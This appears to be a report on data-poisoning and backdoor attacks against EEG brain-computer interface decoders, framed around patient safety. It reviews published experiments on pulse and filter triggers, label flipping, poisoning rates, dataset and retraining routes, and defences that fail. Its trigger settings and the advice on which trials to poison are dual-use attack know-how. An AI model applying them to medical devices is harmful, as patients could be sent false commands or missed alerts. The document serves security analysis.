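# Data poisoning of EEG brain-computer interfaces: patient safety and device certification

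## What is an EEG brain-computer interface, and what is data poisoning?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands for a machine or an assessment of the person's state. Electroencephalography (EEG) is the most common input because it is cheap and needs no surgery. It records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A machine-learning model called a decoder decodes the signals, having learned from many labelled recordings which patterns go with which intention. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of those recordings to change what the trained decoder does.

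EEG interfaces do several quite different jobs. A speller lets someone who can neither move nor speak pick letters by paying attention to them. A stroke-rehabilitation system detects the attempt to move a weak hand and answers it with movement. Seizure-detection software issues no command at all; it scans the EEG and alerts a clinician. Seizure detection and stroke rehabilitation have gone furthest into medicine: hospitals run software that flags probable seizures in long recordings, and in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an EEG-driven hand brace, the IpsiHand, for stroke patients. Spellers have reached some patients, mostly through research projects. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*, point to systems with which people with severe paralysis have communicated, drawn pictures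 and steered telepresence robots. Wheelchairs and exoskeletons under EEG control remain mainly a matter for research. (Implanted interfaces, which record from inside the skull, come in below only where their evidence or their rules bear on EEG devices.)

### From electrode to command

Several poisoning experiments use a public dataset recorded from four disabled and four healthy people. Each person faced a laptop on which six images flashed in random order and concentrated on one image, and the system had to identify that image. The cap had 32 electrodes, and the amplifier measured the voltage at each of them 2,048 times a second.

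Most of that stream is useless for the purpose. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) prepared it in the usual way. They kept only the frequencies between 1 and 40 cycles per second (hertz), which removes slow drift and mains hum, and reduced the rate to 128 values a second per channel. Then they cut out the one second that followed each flash. Each labelled segment is called a trial. In this study, a trial is a grid of 32 channels by 128 time points, or 4,096 numbers, with the label "target" or "non-target".

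The decoder takes the grid and returns a label. Schirrmeister and colleagues write this as a function f(X; θ), where X is the trial and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training adjusts θ so that the function's outputs match the labels of the example trials as closely as possible. One part of the function extracts features, such as the strength of a rhythm or the height of a wave, and another part sorts them into classes. Older methods do this in two separate steps, while neural networks learn both together. In both cases, the decoder learns which voltage patterns mean "target" only from the labelled trials, so anyone who can change those trials can change θ.

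The device then acts on the label by typing a letter or closing the brace on the hand, and the user sees or feels the result. *EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2016) lists this feedback as the last of five stages, after data collection, signal processing, feature extraction and classification. Feedback closes the loop because the user reacts to what the device did, and that reaction appears in the next stretch of EEG.

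### Three signals

The published poisoning experiments rely mostly on three kinds of brain response.

The P300 is a large positive wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare they were watching for. The wave is stronger when the target is rarer. In a typical speller, letters flash in a six-by-six grid, and the letter whose flashes evoke a P300 is the one the user wants.

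The error-related response occurs when a person notices that the machine has made a mistake. Lawhern and colleagues describe a negative deflection about 350 milliseconds after the feedback appears and a positive one at about 500 milliseconds. A speller that detects this response can withdraw the letter it has just chosen. The experiments repeatedly use a dataset from 26 people using a P300 speller, with 340 trials each, in which the decoder must distinguish "good feedback" from "bad feedback".

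Motor imagery is harder to decode. When someone imagines moving the right hand, rhythms at about 8–12 and 18–26 hertz weaken over the movement area on the left side of the brain. No outside stimulus triggers this change, so there is no wave at a predictable moment, and the decoder has to compare the power of rhythms across the scalp. The signal is weak and varies widely between people and within one person. It is also the signal used to control a device by imagining a movement.

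### The decoders under test

Four types of decoder come up again and again, three of them convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters along the data.

EEGNet is a compact network for EEG that first learns frequency filters and then, for each frequency band, a way of combining the electrodes. Lawhern and colleagues built versions with between about 800 and 2,300 parameters. Schirrmeister and colleagues designed DeepCNN and ShallowCNN. DeepCNN has five convolutional layers and needed more than 150,000 parameters on the same data. ShallowCNN has two convolutional layers, followed by operations that in effect measure the power of a rhythm. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for decoding and visualization* (2017), which applies both networks to abnormal EEG, describes the deep one as "fairly generic" and the shallow one as tailored to band power.

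The fourth type is older and simpler. It starts with a spatial filter, a weighted sum of the electrodes, with weights that make the classes easier to tell apart. Developers use xDAWN for evoked waves such as the P300, and common spatial patterns for motor imagery. Logistic regression then turns the filtered features into a probability for each class.

These differences matter for poisoning because a decoder can learn a planted pattern only if its design can represent it. For the same reason, a result on one network may not hold for others.

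### Why developers pool recordings

EEG brain-computer interfaces need a lot of outside data because brains differ. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) notes that different people respond differently to the same stimulus, and that even one person's responses change from session to session. EEG is also noisy, and activity unrelated to the task often affects the recording more than the activity of interest.

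The traditional remedy is calibration, in which a new user completes a session of labelled trials and the developer uses them to fit the decoder to that person. Lawhern and colleagues put this at about 20 minutes for motor imagery. A student volunteer may tolerate that, but it is a serious obstacle for a patient who tires quickly and may have to repeat the session because the signal has shifted. *Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* (Williams, Anik and colleagues, 2025) lists long calibration among the main problems holding such systems back.

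Transfer learning shortens calibration by using other people's recordings. The developer can train a model on data from earlier users, then continue the training briefly on a few trials from the new user (fine-tuning). Another method, Euclidean alignment, needs no labels from the new user. For each person, the developer computes the average covariance matrix R, a table of how strongly the electrodes vary together, and replaces every trial X with R^(−1/2)X. Everyone's average covariance is then the identity matrix, which makes different people's recordings statistically a bit more similar. The developer then trains the model on the whole pool.

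Jiang and colleagues trained their three networks on aligned recordings from everyone but one person, then tested them on that person. With no tampering and no labelled trials from the new user, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) was between 61% and 76%, where guessing would give 50%. That is useful but far from reliable, so developers keep wanting more recordings.

Developers get training recordings from several sources. Labelled brain data are expensive to collect, and according to Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, developers commonly rely on public EEG datasets and open-source preparation software, especially where a team lacks its own neurophysiologists. These datasets differ widely in how people collected and cleaned them, and they come with no guarantee of integrity. They are also small. The ones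 in the experiments above hold recordings from between 7 and 26 people. A manufacturer may also obtain recordings from clinical partners, such as a hospital that runs a study with its device, or pay contractors to record, label or clean data. Recordings from users' own sessions can also be added to the training data when the manufacturer updates the decoder. Some developers skip part of the training by downloading a model that someone else has already trained, so they inherit the effects of data they have never seen.

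### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The adversary's goals can vary widely.

A crude attack aims to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. An attacker could do this by swapping the labels "left hand" and "right hand" on a good share of the trials. Developers can usually detect this kind of attack because it lowers the ordinary performance figures they all check. That check is probably somewhat less reliable for EEG. Where unpoisoned decoders score anywhere from 61% to 76%, a loss of a few points, though not a large one, could be mistaken for the effect of a difficult batch of recordings.

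A backdoor is a more selective fault. The attacker adds a particular pattern, the trigger, to a small number of training trials and gives them all a label of the attacker's choice. The trained decoder works normally until the trigger appears in its input, then returns the attacker's label whatever the user intended. Testing on clean data doesn't reveal the fault, because clean data don't contain the trigger. But NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only known type that requires control over both the training data and the data the finished model receives. The attacker has to gain access to the recordings before training and later get the trigger into the patient's EEG.

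Bagley and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks that degrade a model and treat backdoors as a separate category. This report uses NIST's broader definition, which includes backdoors planted through the training data.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the input to an unpoisoned, already trained decoder just enough to cause a mistake. With the fast gradient sign method, for instance, the attacker uses the decoder's parameters to calculate whether raising or lowering each value in the trial would increase the decoder's error, then shifts each value slightly in that direction. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) cites an attack by Feng and colleagues that lowered the accuracy of EEG models by 77% on average while changing 5% of the data.

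Early research on attacks against EEG decoders focused mostly on evasion. Meng and colleagues turned to backdoors partly because they thought evasion was impractical. An attacker would have to compute a different disturbance for each electrode, know exactly when a trial starts, and insert the result between the preparation software and the decoder, which may be a single unit in a real product. Bagley and colleagues describe universal perturbations, which weaken this objection somewhat because an attacker can compute them once in advance and then add them to any trial. The distinction between evasion and poisoning still matters for safety work because they need different remedies, and checking where the training data came from can catch poisoning but doesn't protect against evasion.

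### Two measures

Backdoor experiments report two numbers, and neither is very informative without the other. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the decoder classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the decoder assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

Suppose someone has poisoned a motor-imagery decoder so that the trigger produces "right hand". The manufacturer tests it on 200 clean trials, 100 for each hand, and it classifies 75 of each correctly. Clean accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75%. A decoder trained on the untouched recordings might have scored 76%, so the result gives no reason for suspicion. If adding the trigger to the 75 correctly classified left-hand trials changes 69 of them to "right hand", the attack success rate is 69 out of 75, or 92%.

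The success rate counts only those 75 trials because the decoder already misclassifies the other 25 left-hand trials as right-hand without any attack, and including them would credit the attacker with the decoder's ordinary errors. If all 100 trials counted, an unpoisoned decoder with the same error rate would show a "success rate" of 25%. Jiang and colleagues exclude such trials for this reason. The correction is substantial for decoders that make this many errors.

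A backdoored image classifier can have a high attack success rate and still lose little clean accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping with backdoors on standard datasets of handwritten digits and clothing images. Flipping labels noticeably lowered ordinary performance. Backdoors succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, while clean accuracy changed by at most about 1.2 percentage points on the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points on the clothing. Scalp EEG is much noisier than these images, so the same figures can't be assumed to hold for EEG decoders. Meng and colleagues had already planted backdoors in EEG decoders, in what they describe as the first poisoning attack on such a system.

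## How does a poisoned recording plant a backdoor in an EEG decoder?

In the attack that Meng and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker adds a small batch of labelled trials to the training data, and ordinary training then plants the backdoor without any change to the developer's software. They released the work as a preprint in 2020 and published a revised version in a journal in 2023. The experiments changed between versions, so it matters which version a figure comes from.

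An earlier evasion attack, *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, made a speller type whatever the attacker chose by adding disturbances too small to notice. Meng and colleagues instead carried out most of their attack during training.

### The poisoned training set

Suppose a developer holds N labelled trials, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}. In the formal account that Meng and colleagues give, the attacker never sees D. The attacker knows only basic facts about it, such as the number of electrodes, the sampling rate, the usual strength of the signal and the meaning of the labels. That is enough to prepare M similar trials a₁, …, a_M, where M is much smaller than N. The attacker adds the trigger k to every one of them and gives them all the same label, y*. The developer then trains on

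D′ = D ∪ {(a₁ + k, y*), …, (a_M + k, y*)}.

Training chooses θ to minimise the total error on this set. With L as the loss, a number that grows as the decoder's output departs from the label, the total is

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(aⱼ + k; θ), y*).

The developer would have minimised the first sum anyway. To shrink the second, the decoder has to output y* for the poisoned trials, but the brain activity in those trials does not reliably indicate y*. For example, y* might be "right hand" while some of the poisoned trials contain imagined left-hand movement. These trials resemble the many in D that are labelled "left hand", so if the decoder started classifying left-hand rhythms as "right hand", the second sum would fall a little and the first would rise a lot.

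The decoder can resolve this conflict by using the pulse, which appears in every poisoned trial, always with the same label, and in no clean trial. Giving weight to the pulse can therefore reduce the second sum while barely increasing the first. Neural networks train by repeatedly adjusting θ in whatever direction lowers the total error, and this direction is easy to find. When the pulse is absent, the extra weight has no effect, so the decoder behaves much as it would have without the poisoned trials.

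This argument holds only if the decoder can detect the pulse, a condition that matters for the results. If the decoder can't, the second sum just contains M trials with partly wrong labels.

### A pulse as the trigger

Meng and colleagues used a trigger they call a narrow period pulse. It rises to a height a for a fraction d of each period T and stays at zero for the rest. In the main experiments, T was 0.2 seconds and d was 10%, which gives five 20-millisecond pulses per second. They added the same pulses to all electrodes.

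A decoder can learn a faint pulse because the pulse repeats. In a one-second P300 trial with 32 channels, it occurs 160 times, or five times per channel. If its height were a fifth of the EEG's typical fluctuation, no single pulse would stand out. But if a decoder averaged the signal over those 160 places, and the fluctuations there were independent, they would shrink by a factor of √160, or about 12.6. The pulse would keep its full height, so it would be about two and a half times as large as the remaining noise. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity. The filters in a convolutional network compute weighted averages of roughly this kind.

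An attacker who doesn't control the device can't know exactly when a trial begins. To allow for this, Meng and colleagues shifted the pulses by a random amount in each poisoned trial, so the decoder was trained on pulses in many positions under the same label. The attack still succeeded far more often than it did on unpoisoned decoders. They consider this tolerance of timing the main practical difference from the earlier evasion attacks.

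### The experiment

Meng and colleagues tested the error-related response, motor imagery and the P300, but not seizure detection or the steady-state visual responses that some spellers use. For each signal type, they trained EEGNet, DeepCNN and the classical spatial-filter decoder that suits it.

The journal version used the following numbers.

| | Error-related response | Motor imagery | P300 |
|---|---|---|---|
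| People in the data used | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Clean training trials | about 2,750 | 4,032 | about 7,250 |
| Poisoned trials | about 137 | 202 | about 363 |
| Attacker's label | good feedback | right hand | target |
| Training runs per setting | 150 | 80 | 70 |

In each run, one randomly chosen person acted as the malicious contributor and supplied the recordings for the poisoned trials. A second person served as the test user, and everyone else supplied the clean training data. The researchers used each person in turn as the test user and repeated the procedure ten times, randomly choosing a new contributor each time.

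The decoder had therefore never seen the test user's EEG, and a pulse learned from one person's recordings had to work on another's. This is a harder test than training and testing on the same people, and it resembles what happens when a developer pools recordings. Jiang and colleagues later studied this attack route for transfer learning.

The preprint used the same general scheme, but its poisoned trials equalled about 10% of the training set, compared with 5% in the journal version. For motor imagery, Meng and colleagues combined 160 poisoned trials from one contributor with 1,664 clean ones.

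Decoders trained only on clean data, with the pulse added at test time, served as a comparison. Their results show how much the pulse disrupts decoding by itself, as any interference might.

### How often it worked

In the preprint, the pulse alone rarely fooled an unpoisoned EEGNet on the error-response data, with success rates between 2% and 9%. After poisoning, the success rate was 17% with the weakest pulse, 77% with the middle one and 91% with the strongest. With the weakest pulse, the backdoor mostly failed even when there were a tenth as many poisoned trials as training trials.

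The journal version varies the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%. On the P300 data, a rate of 1% gave an average attack success of about 80%. On the error-response and motor-imagery data, attack success reached 60% at a poisoning rate of about 4%.

These percentages of the training set would be larger shares of a single contributor's data. One percent of the P300 training set is about 73 trials, and each person in that dataset supplied roughly 3,300, so the contributor would have to alter about one trial in 45. For the error response, 4% is about 110 of a person's 340 trials, and for motor imagery it is about 161 of 576. A developer who inspected that contributor's data separately would therefore have many altered trials to find in those two cases.

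The trigger at test time didn't have to match the one used in training. On the P300 data, pulses with amplitudes between 0.6% and 1.5% of the raw signal's typical variation gave similar success rates. Moderate changes to the pulse's period and width also made little difference. Much slower pulses, one per second, worked less well on the error-response and motor-imagery data. The decoder had apparently learned to respond to something like brief, regular jumps rather than one exact waveform. This tolerance helps an attacker, but it might also let a tester set off such a backdoor with an approximate guess at its trigger.

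Meng and colleagues also planted several backdoors in one decoder. In the motor-imagery experiment, they assigned a different trigger waveform to each of the four classes (left hand, right hand, tongue and feet), and the attack success rates were generally well above the baseline. With several triggers, an attacker could choose which command to force instead of being limited to one.

Standard cleaning mostly failed to remove the pulse. Three methods were tested with EEGNet: the surface Laplacian, which emphasises activity local to each electrode; common average referencing, which subtracts the average signal across all electrodes from each electrode's signal; and artifact subspace reconstruction, which rebuilds stretches of signal that look abnormal. Artifact subspace reconstruction lowered attack success on the error-response data. All three methods lowered it on the P300 data when the trigger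 was a chirp, a wave of changing frequency. They had little effect in most other combinations of method, data and trigger.

Average referencing cancels any signal that is identical at every electrode, but it only weakens a pulse confined to some of them. The researchers found that pulses on 10% to 30% of the channels were about as effective as pulses on all of them.

### How well hidden is it?

Meng and colleagues say the attack is hard to notice because the poisoned decoder stays accurate on clean trials, the poisoned EEG looks normal, and few trials are poisoned. The first two reasons need qualifying.

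Clean accuracy changed little in most settings. In the journal version's main comparison, Meng and colleagues describe balanced accuracy after poisoning as very close to the baseline. The preprint contains clear exceptions, all with the weakest pulse on P300 data. EEGNet's clean accuracy fell from 0.667 to 0.563, and that of xDAWN with logistic regression fell from 0.638 to 0.480. A developer with an earlier version of the decoder to compare against would probably investigate losses of 10 and 16 percentage points, although how reliably a clean test detects a given loss depends on the number of people and trials in it.

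The condition mentioned earlier probably explains this. The pulse measured only 0.1% of the raw signal's typical variation, perhaps too little for the decoder to pick up reliably. In that case, the poisoned trials act as ordinary mislabelled trials. Most flashes in a P300 session are non-targets, and the attacker has labelled a batch of them "target", so the decoder learns to classify too many flashes as targets. It then makes more mistakes on the non-targets, which make up most of the test. If this is right, making the trigger fainter hides it better in the recording, but it also worsens the decoder's performance, which makes the attack easier to notice.

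The journal version doesn't test this result, because its weakest P300 pulse is 0.5%, five times as strong. It also switches to balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. This would partly mask a shift towards "target", because the decoder misclassifies more non-targets but correctly detects some additional targets. The published claim of unchanged accuracy therefore holds for the pulses tested in the journal version, but the preprint shows that it doesn't extend to every faint pulse.

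How noticeable the pulse seems depends on what it is compared with. In the journal version, the pulse height is 0.5% to 1.5% of the standard deviation of the EEG, averaged over channels, for P300, and 30% to 50% for motor imagery. Meng and colleagues attribute the gap to very different raw signal magnitudes, possibly due to hardware and experimental design.

A pulse that is only 1% of the raw signal may be much larger relative to the filtered signal that the decoder receives. The 1–40 hertz filter removes slow drift, which can be much larger than the brain activity of interest. But a pulse that repeats five times a second has its energy at 5, 10, 15 hertz and so on, and much of that passes through. In a hypothetical case where drift made the raw signal 50 times as variable as the filtered one, the 1% pulse would be half as high as the typical fluctuation after filtering, or somewhat less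 because the filter also rounds off the pulse and lowers it.

Meng and colleagues show trials before and after filtering and judge that the poisoned ones look like normal EEG, but they show only one example trial per dataset. They don't report testing whether EEG specialists, or software that searches for regular patterns, could pick out poisoned trials. Software might do much better than people, because averaging the power spectra of many poisoned trials should reveal peaks at multiples of 5 hertz. The random starting points wouldn't prevent this, since a power spectrum ignores timing. But Meng and colleagues are probably right that many developers never look at raw trials.

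One decoder, common spatial patterns with logistic regression, appeared to resist the attack. Attack success on motor imagery was low, and the journal version describes the decoder as strongly resilient. In the preprint, however, it performed near chance on motor imagery in any case. Because it had hardly learned to tell the hands apart, the low attack success is weak evidence of security.

The decoder may also have missed the pulse because common spatial patterns measure the signal's variance, roughly its power, and the pulse adds little variance. A pulse with height a that is on for a fraction d of the time adds a variance of a²d(1 − d). With a height of half a standard deviation and d = 0.1, that is about 2% of the signal's variance, which is easily lost among the normal differences between trials. If so, the decoder is insensitive to this particular trigger, and a different one could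 still work.

### A filter as the trigger

A later experiment supports that reading. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) replaces the pulse with a filter, which recomputes each value of a trial as a weighted sum of values already in it. In the formal account above, the poisoned trial a + k becomes h(a), where h is the filter. The attacker still poisons a small share of trials, labels them all y*, and later applies the same filter to the input. The attacker adds no separate wave, so the decoder learns to associate the label with an altered relation among the values.

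The experiments poisoned 5% of the training trials and included decoders trained within one person and across people. Common spatial patterns with logistic regression, the type of decoder that had resisted the pulse, again did poorly at its proper task, with 42.5% accuracy on four-class motor imagery, where guessing gives 25%. Yet the filter attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

That makes sense if the decoder's design determines which triggers it can learn. Common spatial patterns measure signal strength, which a filter can raise or lower throughout a trial. The contrast between 42.5% and 98% also shows that low accuracy doesn't protect a decoder from a backdoor, since a decoder that reads brain activity poorly can still detect a trigger well. The same filter leaves a similar mark every time, whereas brain activity varies from person to person and moment to moment.

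A filter might be harder to find than a pulse. Laboratories use different amplifiers and preparation software, all of which filter the recordings, so an unusual frequency profile is not suspicious in itself. But the evidence on concealment is weaker for the filter than for the pulse. The paper's plots meant to show how little the signal changes depict a different filter, which the researchers designed for an evasion attack on a finished decoder. The backdoor filter may change the signal more.

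The results table also seems to contain a mistake. In the tests across people, the attack figures for xDAWN with logistic regression on P300 data are the same as those for the error response. Two datasets are very unlikely to produce identical values by chance, so those P300 entries are best ignored. The motor-imagery result doesn't depend on them.

### Flipped labels without a trigger

An attacker who can change the labels doesn't need a trigger. *Data Poisoning Attacks on EEG Signal-based Risk Assessment Systems* (Zhang, Umar and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that alter only the labels and leave the EEG untouched. In the notation above, the attacker replaces some pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in D with (xᵢ, y′ᵢ), where y′ᵢ is wrong. This is availability poisoning, and it damages the decoder for every user all the time.

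Their system uses EEG to sort people into four categories of workplace "insider risk" (low, normal, medium and high), and is not a medical device. The data came from 17 people wearing an inexpensive headset with five electrodes. Each of the 1,550 samples consists of 25 numbers, one for each of five frequency bands at each electrode. The researchers trained the system on 80% of the samples and tested it on the other 20%.

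Zhang and colleagues compared four classifiers. AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers, each focusing on the errors of the ones before it, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network. The nearest-neighbour method gives a sample the label of the training samples most like it. In one version of the attack, they changed the other labels to "high risk". Accuracy on the test samples, in percent, was as follows.

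| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.68 | 96.77 | 73.87 | 50.32 | 24.19 |
| Random forest | 90.97 | 86.77 | 60.97 | 34.51 | 24.19 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 76.13 | 43.55 | 42.26 | 39.68 | 24.19 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 78.71 | 57.42 | 41.61 | 24.19 |

In the last column, all four classifiers label every test sample "high risk", which is correct for the 75 of 310 that belong in that category. They do this because the four categories are about equally common, so flipping 75% of the labels to "high risk" leaves nearly every training sample with that label.

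The researchers very probably flipped one complete category at a time, because AdaBoost's scores closely match what that would produce. With 25% of the labels flipped, a classifier that learned perfectly from the altered labels would never recognise the missing category and would get everything else right. Its accuracy would be 75%, and its average precision (the share of its answers in each category that are correct, averaged over the four categories) would be 62.5%. AdaBoost scored 73.87% and 61.68%. With 50% flipped, the expected scores are 50% and 33.3%, and AdaBoost scored 50.32% and 33.19%.

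AdaBoost therefore lost whole categories and remained almost perfect on the others. A table of results by category would reveal this pattern immediately, but a single accuracy figure would conceal it. Zhang, Umar and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction in *Explainable Data Poison Attacks on Human Emotion Evaluation Systems*, a longer companion paper on the same data. Random flipping is meant to reduce accuracy across all classes, while deliberate flipping is meant to make the system misclassify one particular class and need not reduce overall accuracy much.

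In the other version of the attack, each flipped label moved up one category, and "high risk" became "low risk". With 25% of the labels flipped, three of the four classifiers lost less accuracy than when every flipped label became "high risk". The random forest, for example, kept 80% accuracy instead of 61%. With 75% flipped, accuracy fell to between 14.5% and 21.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because most of the training labels were wrong in a consistent way and the classifiers learned that pattern.

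At a poisoning rate of 5%, three of the classifiers lost less than five percentage points in both versions. The exception was the multilayer perceptron, which lost more than 32 points from 62 flipped labels. That drop is somewhat suspect because the perceptron's accuracy was exactly 43.55% in both versions of the attack, and flipping five times as many labels hardly lowered it further. Unstable training could produce this pattern, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show whether it did.

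These results are limited evidence about EEG interfaces because Zhang and colleagues split the data by sample, so the same people probably appear in both the training and test sets. That makes the task much easier and may explain AdaBoost's 99.68% on clean data, which is far higher than decoders reach on new people. The paper also wrongly describes the pulse used by Meng and colleagues as a defense against poisoning, when it is the trigger of the attack.

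Flipping labels had much less effect per poisoned trial than planting a pulse. Poisoning 1% of trials gave the P300 backdoor a success rate of about 80%, while flipping 5% of labels lowered the accuracy of most of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers by a few percentage points. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison. However, an attacker can flip labels with access to the label file alone, whereas a backdoor also requires changing the signal, both in the training recordings and later at the device.

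## How can poisoned data reach a patient through shared datasets and retraining?

An attacker can alter a decoder's training data without breaking into the manufacturer's computers, because much of that data comes from elsewhere. A developer may use outside datasets, downloaded models and users' own recordings, and may also combine models trained at several hospitals (federated training). These four routes require different kinds of access, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

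| Route | What the attacker must be able to alter | Evidence on EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Public or purchased dataset | Some labelled trials, before the developer obtains them | Researchers have planted backdoors this way in the laboratory |
| Pretrained model | The model's training data, or the model file itself | Shown indirectly with small networks, apparently untested with large ones |
| Federated training | Recordings or model updates at one site, or the central server | Tests with wrong labels and altered features; backdoors only argued |
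| Recalibration during use | A user's stored recordings, their labels, or the retraining software | An argument from the way EEG changes over time |

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a public dataset without access to the later user's data or system, as Bagley and colleagues write, but needs such access to set the backdoor off.

### A dataset poisoned before download

Jiang and colleagues tested the dataset route in detail. In their scenario, the attacker collects genuine EEG, poisons part of it and offers the dataset for download. People who download such data usually fill in a form with their affiliation, so the attacker might learn which teams are using it. A developer then trains a decoder on these recordings and a new user's, which completes the attack.

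The experiments used four datasets: P300 recordings from eight people, error-related responses from 16, and two sets of imagined left- and right-hand movements, from nine and seven people. For each of three models (EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN), the researchers left each person out of training in turn to serve as the new user, and they repeated the procedure five times.

Jiang and colleagues poisoned a trial by choosing one from outside the attacker's class, adding the same pulse to every electrode and changing the label. The pulse lasted 0.2 seconds and repeated once a second. Its height was 0.2% of the signal's standard deviation on the P300 data, 15% and 30% on the two motor-imagery sets, and 100% on the error-response data. They describe a poisoned trial as almost identical to a clean one, but their example is a motor-imagery trial with a 30% pulse, and the 100% pulse is a much less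 subtle change.

### Why alignment leaves the trigger in place

The developer aligns the recordings after the attacker has poisoned them, and alignment changes every trial, so it might be expected to spoil the trigger. Euclidean alignment, introduced earlier, replaces every trial X with R^(−1/2)X, where R is the person's average covariance matrix. For N trials, it is

R = (1/N) Σₙ XₙXₙᵀ,

where each trial has one row per electrode and one column per time point. A poisoned trial is X + **1**k, where k is the pulse written as a row of values over time and **1** is a column of ones that copies it to every electrode. Alignment turns this into

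R^(−1/2)(X + **1**k) = R^(−1/2)X + (R^(−1/2)**1**)k.

The first term is the aligned EEG. In the second term, k is unchanged. Alignment mixes electrodes with one another but never mixes time points, so the pulse keeps its shape and rhythm and only its strength varies from electrode to electrode. That variation differs between people because their matrices differ. A network with filters that run along the time axis can still find the same pulse in everyone. (The poisoned trials also enter the average R, but when they are few, they change it only slightly.)

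### Some trials are more useful to poison

Jiang and colleagues found that it matters which trials the attacker poisons. Some of their selection strategies favour trials that a clean decoder classifies with high confidence. If such a trial contains strong evidence for the left hand and the attacker labels it "right hand", the network has to give the pulse enough weight to override that evidence. With an ambiguous trial, the network might fit the false label by slightly shifting the ordinary boundary between the classes, and it would then learn less about the pulse.

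Other strategies spread the poisoned trials across many kinds of recording, so the backdoor works on a wider range of inputs. Choosing trials by both the decoder's confidence and the variety of recordings generally worked best. The attacker needs a decoder to measure confidence, but it doesn't have to be the developer's. With 10% of the trials poisoned, attacks succeeded far more often than on clean networks, even when the attacker's and developer's decoders had different designs.

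The table gives attack success rates, in percent, with 5% of the trials poisoned. In each cell, the first number is for choosing the poisoned trials at random, and the second is for the best of six selection strategies.

| | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 83 / 94 | 79 / 93 | 32 / 50 |
| Error-related response | 78 / 94 | 76 / 92 | 38 / 78 |
| Motor imagery, nine people | 97 / 99 | 62 / 87 | 5 / 30 |
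| Motor imagery, seven people | 73 / 86 | 56 / 87 | 33 / 93 |
| Average | 83 / 93 | 68 / 89 | 27 / 62 |

On networks trained without poisoned data, the pulse succeeded no more than 5% of the time on average.

Five percent of the trials can be very little EEG. In the nine-person motor-imagery set, eight people supplied 144 trials each, or 1,152 in total, so the attacker poisoned about 58. At three seconds per trial, that is less than three minutes of recording, yet the attack had a 97% success rate against EEGNet even when the poisoned trials were selected at random.

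Clean accuracy mostly changed little. The largest loss was about six percentage points, for ShallowCNN on the nine-person dataset with one of the confidence-based strategies. On the seven-person dataset, the same network's clean accuracy rose from 65.9% to 71.5% after random poisoning. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the network, so the comparison is probably noisy, and swings that large could easily hide a small loss.

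### What happens when the developer keeps training

A developer would usually fine-tune the network on a few labelled trials from the new user, and these clean trials might remove the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues tested this by labelling 20% of the new user's trials and retraining all the layers of each poisoned network on them. With random selection, average attack success fell from 83% to 48% for EEGNet, from 68% to 18% for DeepCNN and from 27% to 5% for ShallowCNN. With the best selection, it was still 69%, 44% and 38% after retraining.

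The averages combine very different results. With random selection, attack success against EEGNet fell from 83% to 11% on the P300 data but only from 97% to 73% on the nine-person motor-imagery data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning masks small pulses more easily, but the pulse was fairly small in both of these datasets. The amount of clean data may also matter, since twenty percent of a person's recordings is about 660 trials in the P300 set and 29 in the nine-person set. If so, patients face a trade-off, because transfer learning is meant to shorten calibration, and a shorter calibration leaves less clean data to weaken a backdoor. More clean trials may not be enough, however, because attacks with well-chosen trials still did well when the researchers varied the share of labelled trials for EEGNet on the nine-person set.

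Data augmentation helped less. The developer adds altered copies of the training trials to make the decoder more robust, using changes such as extra noise, a different amplitude, shifted frequencies or weakened channels. With random selection, the attack's success rate against EEGNet stayed between 69% and 97%. One likely reason is that the training set still contained the original poisoned trials, with the trigger intact. Shifting frequencies lowered the success rate against DeepCNN on the P300 data from 79% to 49%, but adding noise raised the rate against ShallowCNN from 32% to 57%, so augmentation can also make the attack easier.

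The attack did worst when the task changed. The other people were recorded imagining left- and right-hand movements, while the new user imagined moving the tongue or the right hand. Even with 20% of the trials poisoned, attacks using randomly selected trials succeeded only 25% of the time against EEGNet, 20% against DeepCNN and 7% against ShallowCNN. Choosing trials more carefully made little difference.

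This experiment used a different alignment method, with a separate matrix for each class, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it distorts the trigger. But those matrices also mix signals only across electrodes, so they can't change the pulse's timing. The distortion may be part of the explanation, though Jiang and colleagues changed the task along with the alignment method. They also report no attack success rate for an unpoisoned network in this setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the backdoor remained.

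### Why did ShallowCNN resist?

Model capacity can't fully explain why ShallowCNN was harder to poison. Jiang and colleagues think it has little capacity to memorise the trigger, and it is smaller than DeepCNN, but EEGNet is also compact and was the easiest of the three to poison.

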